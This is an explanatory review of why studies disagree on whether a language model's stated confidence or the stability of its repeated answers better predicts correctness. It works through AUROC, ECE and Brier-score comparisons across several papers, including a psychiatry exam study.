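# Stated confidence and answer stability as predictors of language-model correctness: why studies disagree

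## The two signals and the scores used to judge them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. People who cannot check an answer still have two easy ways to judge it. They can ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answer stays the same. Both methods need only ordinary access to the model, so they work for commercial systems whose internals are closed to outsiders. Developers use these signals to decide which answers to show users directly, which to send to a person for checking, and when the program should decline to answer.

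Studies disagree about which signal works. Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, put 150 multiple-choice questions to three OpenAI models. The stability of the answers correlated with correctness at up to 0.68, while the confidence that GPT-4 and GPT-4o stated had a correlation of about zero. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two newer models on trivia questions and found the opposite order: stated confidence reached an AUROC of about 0.95 and stability stayed under 0.80. (AUROC measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.)

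That gap may partly reflect real differences in the models and questions, but it also comes partly from how each team asked for confidence, what it counted as stability and which statistic it reported. Separating these causes requires exact definitions.

### One question asked both ways

To get a model's *stated confidence*, a researcher asks it to answer a question and then give a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be right. For example, if asked when the first Tour de France took place, the model might return 1903 and 85, which is a stated confidence of 0.85. Papers also call this verbalized, verbal or self-reported confidence.

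To get *answer stability*, the researcher drops the instruction and sends the bare question ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. Suppose 1903 comes back seven times, 1904 twice and 1902 once. The majority answer is 1903 and the stability is 0.7:

stability = (samples that give the majority answer) / K

Here K, the sample budget, is the number of times the model is asked the question. Stability is also called self-consistency, agreement, support or consensus.

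Both definitions have variants. Hanss and colleagues asked for confidence before the model answered, while Meyer and colleagues asked for it in the same response as the answer. When a model is sampled several times, it can state its confidence in each sample. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, average only the numbers from samples that gave the majority answer. The wording of the request also matters. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked small models to give a number, to pick one of five verbal labels, and to choose between answering and passing when errors were penalized. The rank correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, too low to treat them as measures of the same quantity.

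Definitions of stability vary less, but studies still calculate it differently. Meyer and colleagues keep the model's original answer fixed and count how many of three extra answers match it. Hanss and colleagues use the variance of the answer frequencies, which is 0.2 when all ten samples pick the same one of five options and 0 when the samples spread evenly. With free-text answers, researchers also need a way to decide when two answers are the same, since "1903" and "in July 1903" should count as a match.

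### What repeated samples measure

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and one is drawn at random. The *sampling temperature* T controls how random the draw is by replacing each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. At T = 0 the program always takes the most likely token, so every repetition returns essentially the same text. Stability is then 1 for every question and cannot help predict which answers are correct.

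The temperature therefore changes the stability score even when the model's knowledge stays the same. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first makes up about 60% of samples at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it makes up about 78%, because squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Stability scores measured at different temperatures are thus not directly comparable.

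Stability estimates the share of a model's outputs that give the same answer. More samples make the estimate more precise. If the true share is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty. But the share is a property of the model, and taking more samples does not bring it any closer to the probability that the answer is true.

Stable answers are usually expected to be correct more often because there is one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that doesn't know the fact should vary its guesses. However, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists reasons why a model may instead repeat a false answer: a memorized rule of thumb, a misconception that every sample shares, or a habit of preferring the option in a certain position. Any of these can make a false answer as stable as a fact the model has learned well.

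Stated confidence is not calculated from the spread of answers. A model could in principle give a low number to an answer that never changes, which would be useful when that answer is wrong. It could just as easily give every answer a confidence of 95.

### Which answer has to be right

Researchers must choose what counts as success before they can score a signal. The studies use three targets: whether the first answer is right, whether the majority answer is right, and what share of the sampled answers is right.

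Suppose the correct option is B, and ten samples give A six times and B four times, with B coming first. The first answer is right, the majority answer is wrong, and the share of right samples is 0.4. Stability is 0.6 whichever of these three targets is used, but it is the stability of A. A study that uses this score to predict whether the first answer is right is therefore judging B by the stability of A. Meyer and colleagues avoid this mismatch by counting only the samples that match the original answer. The three targets can differ only when the samples disagree.

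Ding reports the rank correlation of stability with two of the targets, the majority answer's correctness and the share of right samples. For the small model gpt-4.1-nano on graduate-level science questions, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.12 respectively, and the confidence interval for the second included zero. For gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the second correlation was the higher one, at 0.54 against 0.38. Arithmetic helps to explain this. When the majority answer is right, the share of right samples equals the stability, so the two rise together. When it is wrong, the share can be at most one minus the stability, so it must be low when stability is high. The second case is more common for a model that is mostly wrong, as nano was here.

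| Study | Samples and temperature | Stability score | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanss and colleagues | 10, at 0.6 | Variance of answer frequencies | First answer |
| Meyer and colleagues | 3 extra, at 0.8 for one model and the provider's default for the other | Share of extra answers that match the original | Original answer |
| Del and colleagues | Up to 8, at 0.6 or 1.0 depending on the model | Share on the majority answer | Majority answer |
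| Ding | 50, at 1.0 | Share on the majority answer | Majority answer; as a second target, share of right samples |

The share of correct samples should be used only as a target, never as the signal, because computing it requires the answer key. It is easily confused with self-consistency. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample "self-consistency", but its explanation refers to the number of correct samples per question. If that is the score, the near-perfect result shows only that a model that answers a question correctly in every sample will probably answer it correctly again.

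### AUROC, ECE and the Brier score

*AUROC* stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easiest to understand through pairs. Match every right answer with every wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher score:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score leaves it unchanged. Del and colleagues chose it for that reason, since neither signal gives a reliable probability. A model's stated numbers are often off in scale, and agreement among K samples can take only a few values. Most studies pair correct and incorrect answers across different questions. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) points out that pairing answers to the same question measures a different quantity.

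*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. Sort the N answers into groups with similar scores. For group j, let nⱼ be the number of answers, sⱼ the average score and aⱼ the share of right answers. Then

ECE = Σ (nⱼ/N) × |aⱼ − sⱼ|

ECE is 0 when accuracy matches the average score in every group of answers, so that answers scored near 0.8, for example, are right 80% of the time. The result depends somewhat on how the researcher groups the answers. With a single group, ECE is the gap between the average score and overall accuracy, so overconfidence on some answers can offset underconfidence on others.

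The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. It comes from weather forecasting, and so does the most useful way of taking it apart, which Allan Murphy proposed in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Write ā for overall accuracy and group together the answers that share a score:

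Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = Σ (nⱼ/N) × (aⱼ − sⱼ)²

resolution = Σ (nⱼ/N) × (aⱼ − ā)²

uncertainty = ā(1 − ā)

Forecasters call the first term reliability, although a high value is bad. Resolution is subtracted because it measures something desirable, how well the confidence signal separates questions the model mostly gets right from those it mostly gets wrong. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so no confidence signal can change it.

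Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter way to get the same terms. The method replaces each score with the share of right answers among all answers that had that score. The resulting fall in the Brier score is the calibration error. The resolution is the advantage of these corrected scores over a forecast that always gives the overall accuracy. The three terms add up exactly when the answers in a group share one score, but leave a small remainder when a group mixes different scores, as it must if every answer has its own decimal.

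### Ten questions scored both ways

A model answers ten questions and gets six right. It states a confidence of 0.6 every time. Its stability is 1.0 on six questions, of which it gets five right, and 0.6 on the other four, of which it gets one right.

| | Stated confidence | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.224 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.066 |
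| Resolution | 0 | 0.082 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The constant confidence of 0.6 matches the accuracy of 60%, so its ECE is 0. Because every answer gets the same confidence, all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, and the AUROC is 0.5.

For stability, 15 of the 24 pairs match a right answer at 1.0 with a wrong one at 0.6. Eight pairs tie, five at 1.0 and three at 0.6, and in one pair the wrong answer has the higher stability. Counting each tie as half gives (15 + 4)/24, or 0.79. The calibration is poor. Answers with a stability of 1.0 are right 83% of the time and answers with 0.6 are right 25% of the time, so the weighted gaps are 0.6 × 0.17 and 0.4 × 0.35, which sum to 0.24. The Brier score still slightly favours stability, because its better resolution outweighs its worse calibration.

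A reader who went by ECE alone would pick the signal that is useless for deciding which answers to check. ECE can mislead in this way on real data too. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy, like the forecasts of someone who announces the historical average every day.

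Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. With a few hundred questions whose answers are known, a developer can relabel a stability of 1.0 as 0.83 and 0.6 as 0.25. In the example, this removes all the calibration error, lowers the Brier score to 0.158 and leaves AUROC unchanged. Relabelling cannot help the constant 0.6. The repair also transfers poorly between model families. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, fitted a combination of signals on one family and applied it to another. The ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a combination fitted on the second family.

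### Why a correlation of 0.68 is not an AUROC of 0.68

The psychiatry study reported point-biserial correlations, which are ordinary correlations between a numerical score and a yes-or-no outcome. With m₁ and m₀ for the average score of right and wrong answers, s for the standard deviation of all scores and ā for the share of right answers,

r = (m₁ − m₀)/s × √(ā(1 − ā))

Correlation and AUROC use different scales. A useless score has a correlation of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The correlation formula also includes the spread of the scores and the share of right answers, which AUROC leaves out. The same gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers yields a smaller correlation when the scores vary widely within each group. If the scores do not vary at all, as with the constant 0.6, the correlation is undefined.

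In the example, stability has a correlation of 0.58 with correctness. If the model got 90% of its questions right instead of 60%, while five sixths of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones were still unanimous, AUROC would stay at 0.79 but the correlation would drop to 0.42. McGrath and Meyer, in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, warn psychologists about the same problem, that choosing between a correlation and a standardized difference of means can change a study's conclusion. Spearman's rank correlation, which Ding uses, ignores the distances between scores but still depends on the share of right answers.

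In the psychiatry study, GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times on 90% of the questions it got right and 25% of those it got wrong. These published shares put the AUROC of its stability roughly between 0.79 and 0.86. The two stability scores in the trivia study were similar, at 0.77 and 0.79, so most of the disagreement between the studies is about stated confidence.

### The ceiling that stable errors set

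A stable error is a wrong answer that the model repeats in all or nearly all samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition, in which the answer at temperature 0 is wrong and all fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 have the same meaning as that answer. These errors limit how well stability can predict correctness, however well it works on other answers.

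Let u be the share of wrong answers that are unanimous. A unanimous wrong answer has a stability of 1, the highest value there is. No right answer can beat it. The best a right answer can do is tie, which counts half. The remaining wrong answers, a share of 1 − u, can at most lose to every right answer. So

AUROC ≤ (1 − u) × 1 + u × ½ = 1 − u/2

In the ten-question example, one of the four wrong answers is unanimous, so the ceiling for stability is 0.875. Stability scores only 0.79 because one right answer is also unstable. Meyer and colleagues counted nine errors for one model, four of them unanimous, and eight for the other, two of them unanimous. The ceilings are therefore 0.78 and 0.875. The observed scores were 0.765 and 0.790, so stability came close to its ceiling for the first model.

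The bound also implies that if the observed AUROC is A, at most a fraction 2(1 − A) of the errors were unanimous. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) gives an AUROC range of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement as a confidence signal. At 0.85, at most 30% of the errors were unanimous.

The share u depends on the setup as well as on the model. If the model gives a certain wrong answer with probability 0.9, three samples will all repeat it 73% of the time, ten samples 35% of the time, and fifty samples less than 1% of the time. Drawing more samples therefore raises the ceiling, while lowering the temperature reduces it. Extra samples don't help when the model gives the same wrong answer practically every time.

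When every error is stable (u = 1), the formula gives a ceiling of 0.5. Tan and colleagues tested this case by building test sets in which all the wrong answers were stable errors. They measured semantic entropy, which is related to stability but groups samples by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on matching sets with only unstable errors. The values slightly above 0.5 do not break the bound, which applies to plain agreement on the same samples. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer unstable errors, while the number of stable errors stays level or rises. If so, u rises as models improve, and the ceiling on stability falls.

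Stated confidence avoids this limit because a model can give different numbers to two perfectly stable answers. But a similar limit appears when the numbers cluster at the top of the scale, since no right answer can score higher than a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100. Ghosh and colleagues found that 13,121 of 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher.

Multiple-choice questions put another ceiling on AUROC, this one caused by right answers that are lucky guesses. Althoubi derives the ceiling for a model that either has the answer or picks an option at random. No signal from the model's own output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the two tie on average, and if a share g of the right answers is luck, AUROC cannot exceed 1 − g/2. One model in that study, Gemma-3-12B, got 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions right, compared with 25% expected by chance.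 By this calculation, about 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses, and the ceiling was 0.735. Its stability had an AUROC of 0.605, which would look nearly worthless next to a result from open-ended questions. Althoubi advises against comparing AUROC across answer formats without also reporting this ceiling.

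## The first disagreement: Tian and Xiong, 2023

The dispute over the two signals goes back to two papers from May and June 2023. Researchers had usually measured a model's confidence by its token probabilities, the probabilities it assigns to the words it writes. These were well calibrated in large models trained only to predict text. But companies had started to train their chat models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer, and there were signs that this damaged the calibration. Many companies also kept their models' token probabilities private, so both research teams looked for measures that did not need them.

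Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Just Ask for Calibration* that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that stated confidence was far too high and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Differences between the models cannot explain much of the disagreement, because both teams tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B.

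### Stated confidence against ten samples

Tian and colleagues also tested Claude 1 and Claude 2. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The models answered in a few words, and another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

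The headline result compares stated confidence with the model's "conditional probabilities". The team estimated these by asking each question ten times and taking the share of the majority answer, so they are answer stability with K = 10, not token probabilities. The main tables use this estimate even for Llama 2, whose token probabilities anyone can compute. Using twenty samples for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference.

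The team sampled the closed models at their providers' default settings. For Claude, these included a "top-p" of 0.7, so the program draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. If a single token has at least 70%, the program always picks it, and a one-word answer with a probability of 0.7 gets a stability of 1. Claude's stability scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of the GPT models.

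To get stated confidence, the team asked the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. In other versions, the model gave two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the team kept the guess with the highest probability. The idea came from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The team also had the model express its confidence in phrases such as "almost certain", and converted these to numbers using a survey of 123 people.

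| Model and questions | ECE: stability | ECE: one guess | ECE: four guesses | AUC: stability | AUC: one guess | AUC: four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.869 | 0.879 | 0.896 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.622 | 0.619 |
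| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.915 | 0.839 | 0.814 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.663 | 0.667 |
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.865 | 0.793 | 0.816 |

The AUC here, unlike AUROC, is the average of the accuracies for the most confident 10% of answers, the most confident 20%, and so on. A useless confidence score gets an AUC equal to the model's overall accuracy, so the 0.462 on TruthfulQA does not mean that stability ranked answers worse than chance. The AUC also rises when a method produces more right answers, as majority voting can.

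The five models and three question sets give fifteen comparisons. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than stability in twelve of them when the model gave one guess and in fourteen when it gave four, which supports the paper's claim about calibration. But stated confidence had the higher AUC in only eight of the fifteen, whether the model gave one guess or four. Four of those eight were on TruthfulQA. On trivia and science questions, stability had the higher AUC in six of the ten comparisons.

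Answer stability is hard to use as a predictor of correctness on TruthfulQA because the questions invite common misconceptions, which a model can repeat each time it answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated clearly lower confidence on these questions than on the other two sets, so their stated confidence gave some warning of errors that was missing from the repeated answers.

### Five samples on reasoning questions

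Xiong and colleagues also tested GPT-3 and the small open model Vicuna 13B. Most of their eight question sets required reasoning: arithmetic word problems, date calculations, counting objects, and yes-or-no questions that combine several facts. The other sets included professional law and business ethics.

In their basic prompt, Xiong et al. asked models for an answer and "your confidence in this answer" as a percentage. Most of the stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63.

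The basic prompt also told the model not to explain its answer, which is a severe handicap on arithmetic. GPT-3.5 got 28% of the GSM8K word problems right this way and 80% when it reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, its ECE dropped from 0.66 to 0.10 because its accuracy rose while its stated confidence stayed high, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning gave every GSM8K answer a confidence of 100% and was right 93.6% of the time. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, even though its confidence could not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

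The team then sampled five step-by-step answers to each question from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how well they agreed. The table gives the AUROC of this stability score and of the confidence stated in a single response. Xiong and colleagues took the "Several guesses" prompt from Tian and colleagues.

| Questions | Stated, step by step | Stated, several guesses | Stability, five samples |
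|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K arithmetic | 0.548 | 0.585 | 0.927 |
| Professional law | 0.522 | 0.589 | 0.656 |
| Dates | 0.574 | 0.742 | 0.668 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.598 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| Business ethics | 0.560 | 0.733 | 0.790 |
| Average | 0.564 | 0.652 | 0.730 |

Stability predicted correctness better than confidence stated with the same step-by-step prompt on all five datasets. It also did better than confidence stated with the several-guesses prompt, but most of that lead came from GSM8K, the arithmetic dataset. Without GSM8K, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.681 for stability and 0.669 for stated confidence. The GSM8K comparison is also uneven, because the several-guesses prompt left GPT-3.5 no room to work through the problems, and it got only 23% of them right.

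Xiong and colleagues also combined the two signals. Their simplest method, Avg-Conf, weights each sample by its stated confidence:

Avg-Conf = (sum of the confidences of samples that match the answer) / (sum of all the confidences)

Suppose three samples give the answer 1903 with confidences of 90, 80 and 70, and two give 1904 with confidences of 40 each. The stability of 1903 is 3/5, or 0.6, but its Avg-Conf is 240/320, or 0.75. For GPT-3.5, using Avg-Conf instead of stability raised the average AUROC from 0.730 to 0.745 and lowered the average ECE from 0.187 to 0.148.

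When all five samples agree, the two sums in the Avg-Conf formula are equal and the score is 1, even if the model stated a confidence of 20 every time. The formula therefore discards the stated confidence, which could help detect a wrong answer that the model repeats. Del and colleagues keep that information by averaging the confidences stated for the majority answer.

With GPT-4 and the several-guesses prompt, Avg-Conf no longer improved on plain stability on average, with both at an AUROC of 0.669. Avg-Conf scored higher on five of the six question sets, but on GSM8K it scored 0.410, compared with 0.844 for stability. A more elaborate method, Pair-Rank, uses the order in which the model lists its guesses instead of the numbers it attaches to them, and looks for the answer probabilities that best explain that order. This reduced average ECE from 0.120 to 0.069 but barely changed average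 AUROC, at 0.676.

### Which differences could reverse the verdict

Newer models have replaced all the models in both papers, so the scores are no guide to current systems. The differences in design still matter because later studies make the same choices.

| | Tian and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Factual recall | Mostly reasoning, some professional knowledge |
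| Basic request | Probability that the guess is correct | Confidence in the answer |
| Number of guesses | One, two or four | One in the basic prompt, several in another |
| Samples for stability | 10, at default settings (temperature 1.0 for Llama 2) | 5, at temperature 0.7 |
| Main measures | ECE, Brier score, accuracy against coverage | ECE, AUROC |
| Rescaling of scores | Results with and without | None |

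Part of the conflict is only in the wording of the conclusions. "Better calibrated than stability" is a relative claim, and "overconfident" is an absolute one. Both can be true. With a single guess, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.201 on Tian and colleagues' science questions, slightly worse than its average of 0.180 in Xiong and colleagues' tests. (The match may not be exact, since Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error.)

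Much of the remaining disagreement comes from whether a study measures calibration or discrimination. Tian and colleagues based their headline on ECE, which measures calibration, while Xiong and colleagues' strongest evidence for stability is AUROC, which measures discrimination. In Xiong and colleagues' main comparison, the several-guesses prompt has a slightly better average ECE than stability, 0.178 against 0.187. This lead is uncertain because an appendix lists different values for two of the question sets and an average of 0.246 for the prompt. Ding later found a similar split on graduate-level science questions, where stability had the higher rank correlation with correctness but stated confidence did better on a measure of accuracy against coverage.

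Asking a model for several guesses mainly helps calibration. When the model has to divide its confidence among four answers, it usually gives the top answer a lower number. This reduces overconfidence whether or not the confidence scores get better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-4 on SciQ, going from one guess to four reduced ECE from 0.201 to 0.056, but AUC also fell, from 0.843 to 0.815.

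The prompt's wording matters even when the model gives a single guess. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) compared the two teams' basic prompts and found that Tian and colleagues' version gave better-calibrated scores, especially in large models. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. In *Look It Up* (2025), two wordings of the request produced scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. But the two wordings were similar, and a correlation would not show whether one gave consistently higher scores. Small models remain a problem. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites evidence that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

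How much a model's wrong answers vary depends on the type of question. A model can make a mistake at many points in a calculation, so its wrong results tend to differ from sample to sample, which would explain why stability did so well on GSM8K. Errors of recall are more likely to be stable, which fits the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, where stated confidence did better. But stability can still do better on recall questions, as it had the higher AUC on TriviaQA for three of Tian and colleagues' five models.

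Stated confidence already had a lower ECE than stability in most comparisons before rescaling, so rescaling cannot have reversed the overall result, but it did widen the gap. Tian and colleagues used a fifth of the questions to fit a single exponent β, replaced each probability p with one proportional to p^β, and tested the result on the remaining questions. For GPT-4 on SciQ, this lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.201 to 0.084, but the ECE of stability only from 0.219 to 0.165. Stability may have improved less because one raised to any power is still one, so a unanimous answer keeps a score of 1 however often unanimous answers are wrong. Replacing each stability score with the observed accuracy of answers at that level would not have this limitation.

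### Three ways to score stability

Both teams measured stability as plain agreement. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared it with two alternatives. Let pᵢ be the share of samples that give answer i, with p₁ the largest share and p₂ the second largest, and let m be the number of different answers. Then

agreement = p₁

first-second distance = p₁ − p₂

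entropy score = 1 − (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log m

Entropy measures how evenly the samples spread over the answers. Dividing by log m puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 makes high values mean high stability. For ten samples the three scores can be far apart:

| How ten samples split | Agreement | First-second distance | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
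| 7, 2, 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Agreement cannot distinguish the last two rows. In one, the model is torn between two answers, and in the other it has a clear favourite. The alternatives separate them. None of the three helps with stable errors, because a unanimous answer gets the top score on all of them. (The entropy formula then divides zero by zero, so the score has to be set to 1 by hand.)

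Lyu and colleagues tested eleven models on nine reasoning datasets, sampling 40 answers per question at a temperature of 0.4. To measure stated confidence, they showed each model its finished answer and reasoning and asked how confident it was, as either a percentage or a phrase. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. Codex was an OpenAI model for writing code, and Olmo is an open model with 7 billion parameters.

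| Model | Agreement | First-second distance | Entropy score | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.273 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.181 | 0.154 |
| Olmo, base | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.240 | – | – |
| Olmo, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.250 | – | – |
| Olmo, instruction-tuned with RLHF | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | – | – |

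Stability did better than stated confidence on average for all three OpenAI models, which is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' results on similar questions. Stability also did better in a test of discrimination on GSM8K, where the team classified answers as right or wrong using a cutoff chosen on 100 other questions. The comparison favours stability in one respect, because it uses 40 samples for stability and a single number for stated confidence. But most of the benefit came from the first three to five samples, and the Brier score usually levelled off after 15 to 20.

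StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, is an exception to the averages. Lyu and colleagues report results for each dataset in an extended version of the paper, and on StrategyQA stated phrases did better than every stability score, at 0.329 against 0.376 or more for GPT-3.5 and 0.195 against 0.205 or more for GPT-4.

In the Olmo rows, agreement was the best of the three stability scores for the base model and the worst after RLHF. The team suggests using agreement for models without RLHF and one of the other two scores for models with it, but cautions that the evidence on RLHF comes from a single pair of models.

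Yes-or-no questions help explain the pattern. With only two possible answers, first-second distance equals 2p₁ − 1, and the entropy score also rises whenever p₁ rises. All three scores therefore rank the questions in the same order and have the same AUROC and resolution, so any difference in their Brier scores comes from calibration. On StrategyQA, agreement had the best Brier score for Codex (0.213, against 0.256 for distance) and the worst for GPT-3.5 (0.411, against 0.376), probably because GPT-3.5 repeated its wrong answers more often, so lower scores were closer to its actual accuracy.

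If so, the best variant depends on how far agreement exceeds accuracy in each setup, and RLHF is only a rough guide to that. *Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared agreement and first-second distance on arithmetic problems, using 20 samples per question. For GPT-3.5, agreement had the lower ECE on GSM8K (0.081 against 0.170), contrary to what Lyu and colleagues' advice would suggest for a model trained with RLHF. For Alibaba's Qwen-turbo, distance had the lower ECE (0.127 against 0.154). GPT-3.5 got 85% of these problems right and Qwen-turbo 78%, so the lower scores from distance helped the less accurate model.

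## A psychiatry examination where only stability predicted correctness

Researchers often test both signals on medical examinations because the questions have official answers. The two signals contrast most sharply in the psychiatry test by Hanss and colleagues, who took 150 five-option questions from a practice test for the American board examination. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answer every question ten times, and used a separate prompt to get a confidence score from 1 to 100. They adapted that prompt from Xiong and colleagues but placed it before the answer.

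| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 58.0% | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| Average stability, right / wrong answers | 0.096 / 0.062 | 0.194 / 0.120 | 0.193 / 0.136 |
| Correlation of stability with correctness | 0.304 | 0.682 | 0.590 |
| Average stated confidence, right / wrong answers | 72.8 / 70.9 | 30.8 / 24.1 | 82.0 / 81.8 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with correctness | 0.211 | −0.004 | −0.082 |

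With fᵢ for the share of the ten answers that chose option i, the variance that serves as the stability score is

stability = (Σ fᵢ² − 1/5) / 4

On this scale from 0 to 0.2, a 9–1 split scores 0.155 and a 5–5 split scores 0.075. The score mostly ranks questions as plain agreement would. An exception is six answers for one option and one for each of the others, which scores 0.05, lower than the 5–5 split even though more of the answers agree.

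The score was useful in practice for GPT-4. The published shares imply that its unanimous answers were right about 95% of the time and its other answers only about 40% of the time. Memorization may explain some of this difference, because the questions had been online since March 2020 and a model that had memorized an answer key would be both stable and right.

Several of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For GPT-3.5's stability, the abstract gives a correlation with correctness of 0.340, but the results give 0.304, which fits the published averages. The abstract also describes GPT-3.5's stated confidence as inversely related to correctness, but the table gives a positive correlation of 0.211. The averages also imply a positive correlation, but of only about 0.15. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the reported correlations between stated confidence and correctness are slightly negative, even though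 average confidence was slightly higher on right answers. These errors don't change the main contrast, because every version of the GPT-4 and GPT-4o figures for stated confidence is close to zero.

The study rules out a strong relationship between GPT-4's stated confidence and its correctness, but not a weak one. With 150 questions, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to pass the study's significance threshold of 0.01. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's correlation runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.16, and its upper end corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.6.

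### A forecast made before the answer

The confidence prompt asked how likely the model was to produce an accurate and relevant response, at a point when it had not produced one. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes this forecast from a judgement of a finished answer. With x for the question, z for the reasoning, ŷ for the answer and c = 1 if the answer is right,

confidence before answering = P(c = 1 | x)

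confidence after answering = P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with B 60% of the time and wrongly with C 40% of the time. The ideal forecast before the model answers is 60. The ideal judgement of the finished answer is 100 for B and 0 for C. The ideal judgement, averaged over the answers the model might give, equals the ideal forecast, so the judgement's resolution is at least as high.

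This loss is small when a model nearly always gives the same answer. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on about 80% of the psychiatry questions and GPT-4o on about 75%, so an ideal forecast would have done almost as well as an ideal judgement. But real models are not ideal, and an answer may give them something to check that they lack when forecasting. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports evidence of such a check in a model's internal activations, which explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence just before the answer and about 75% just after it. The paper concludes that stated confidence comes from evaluating how well the question and answer fit together.

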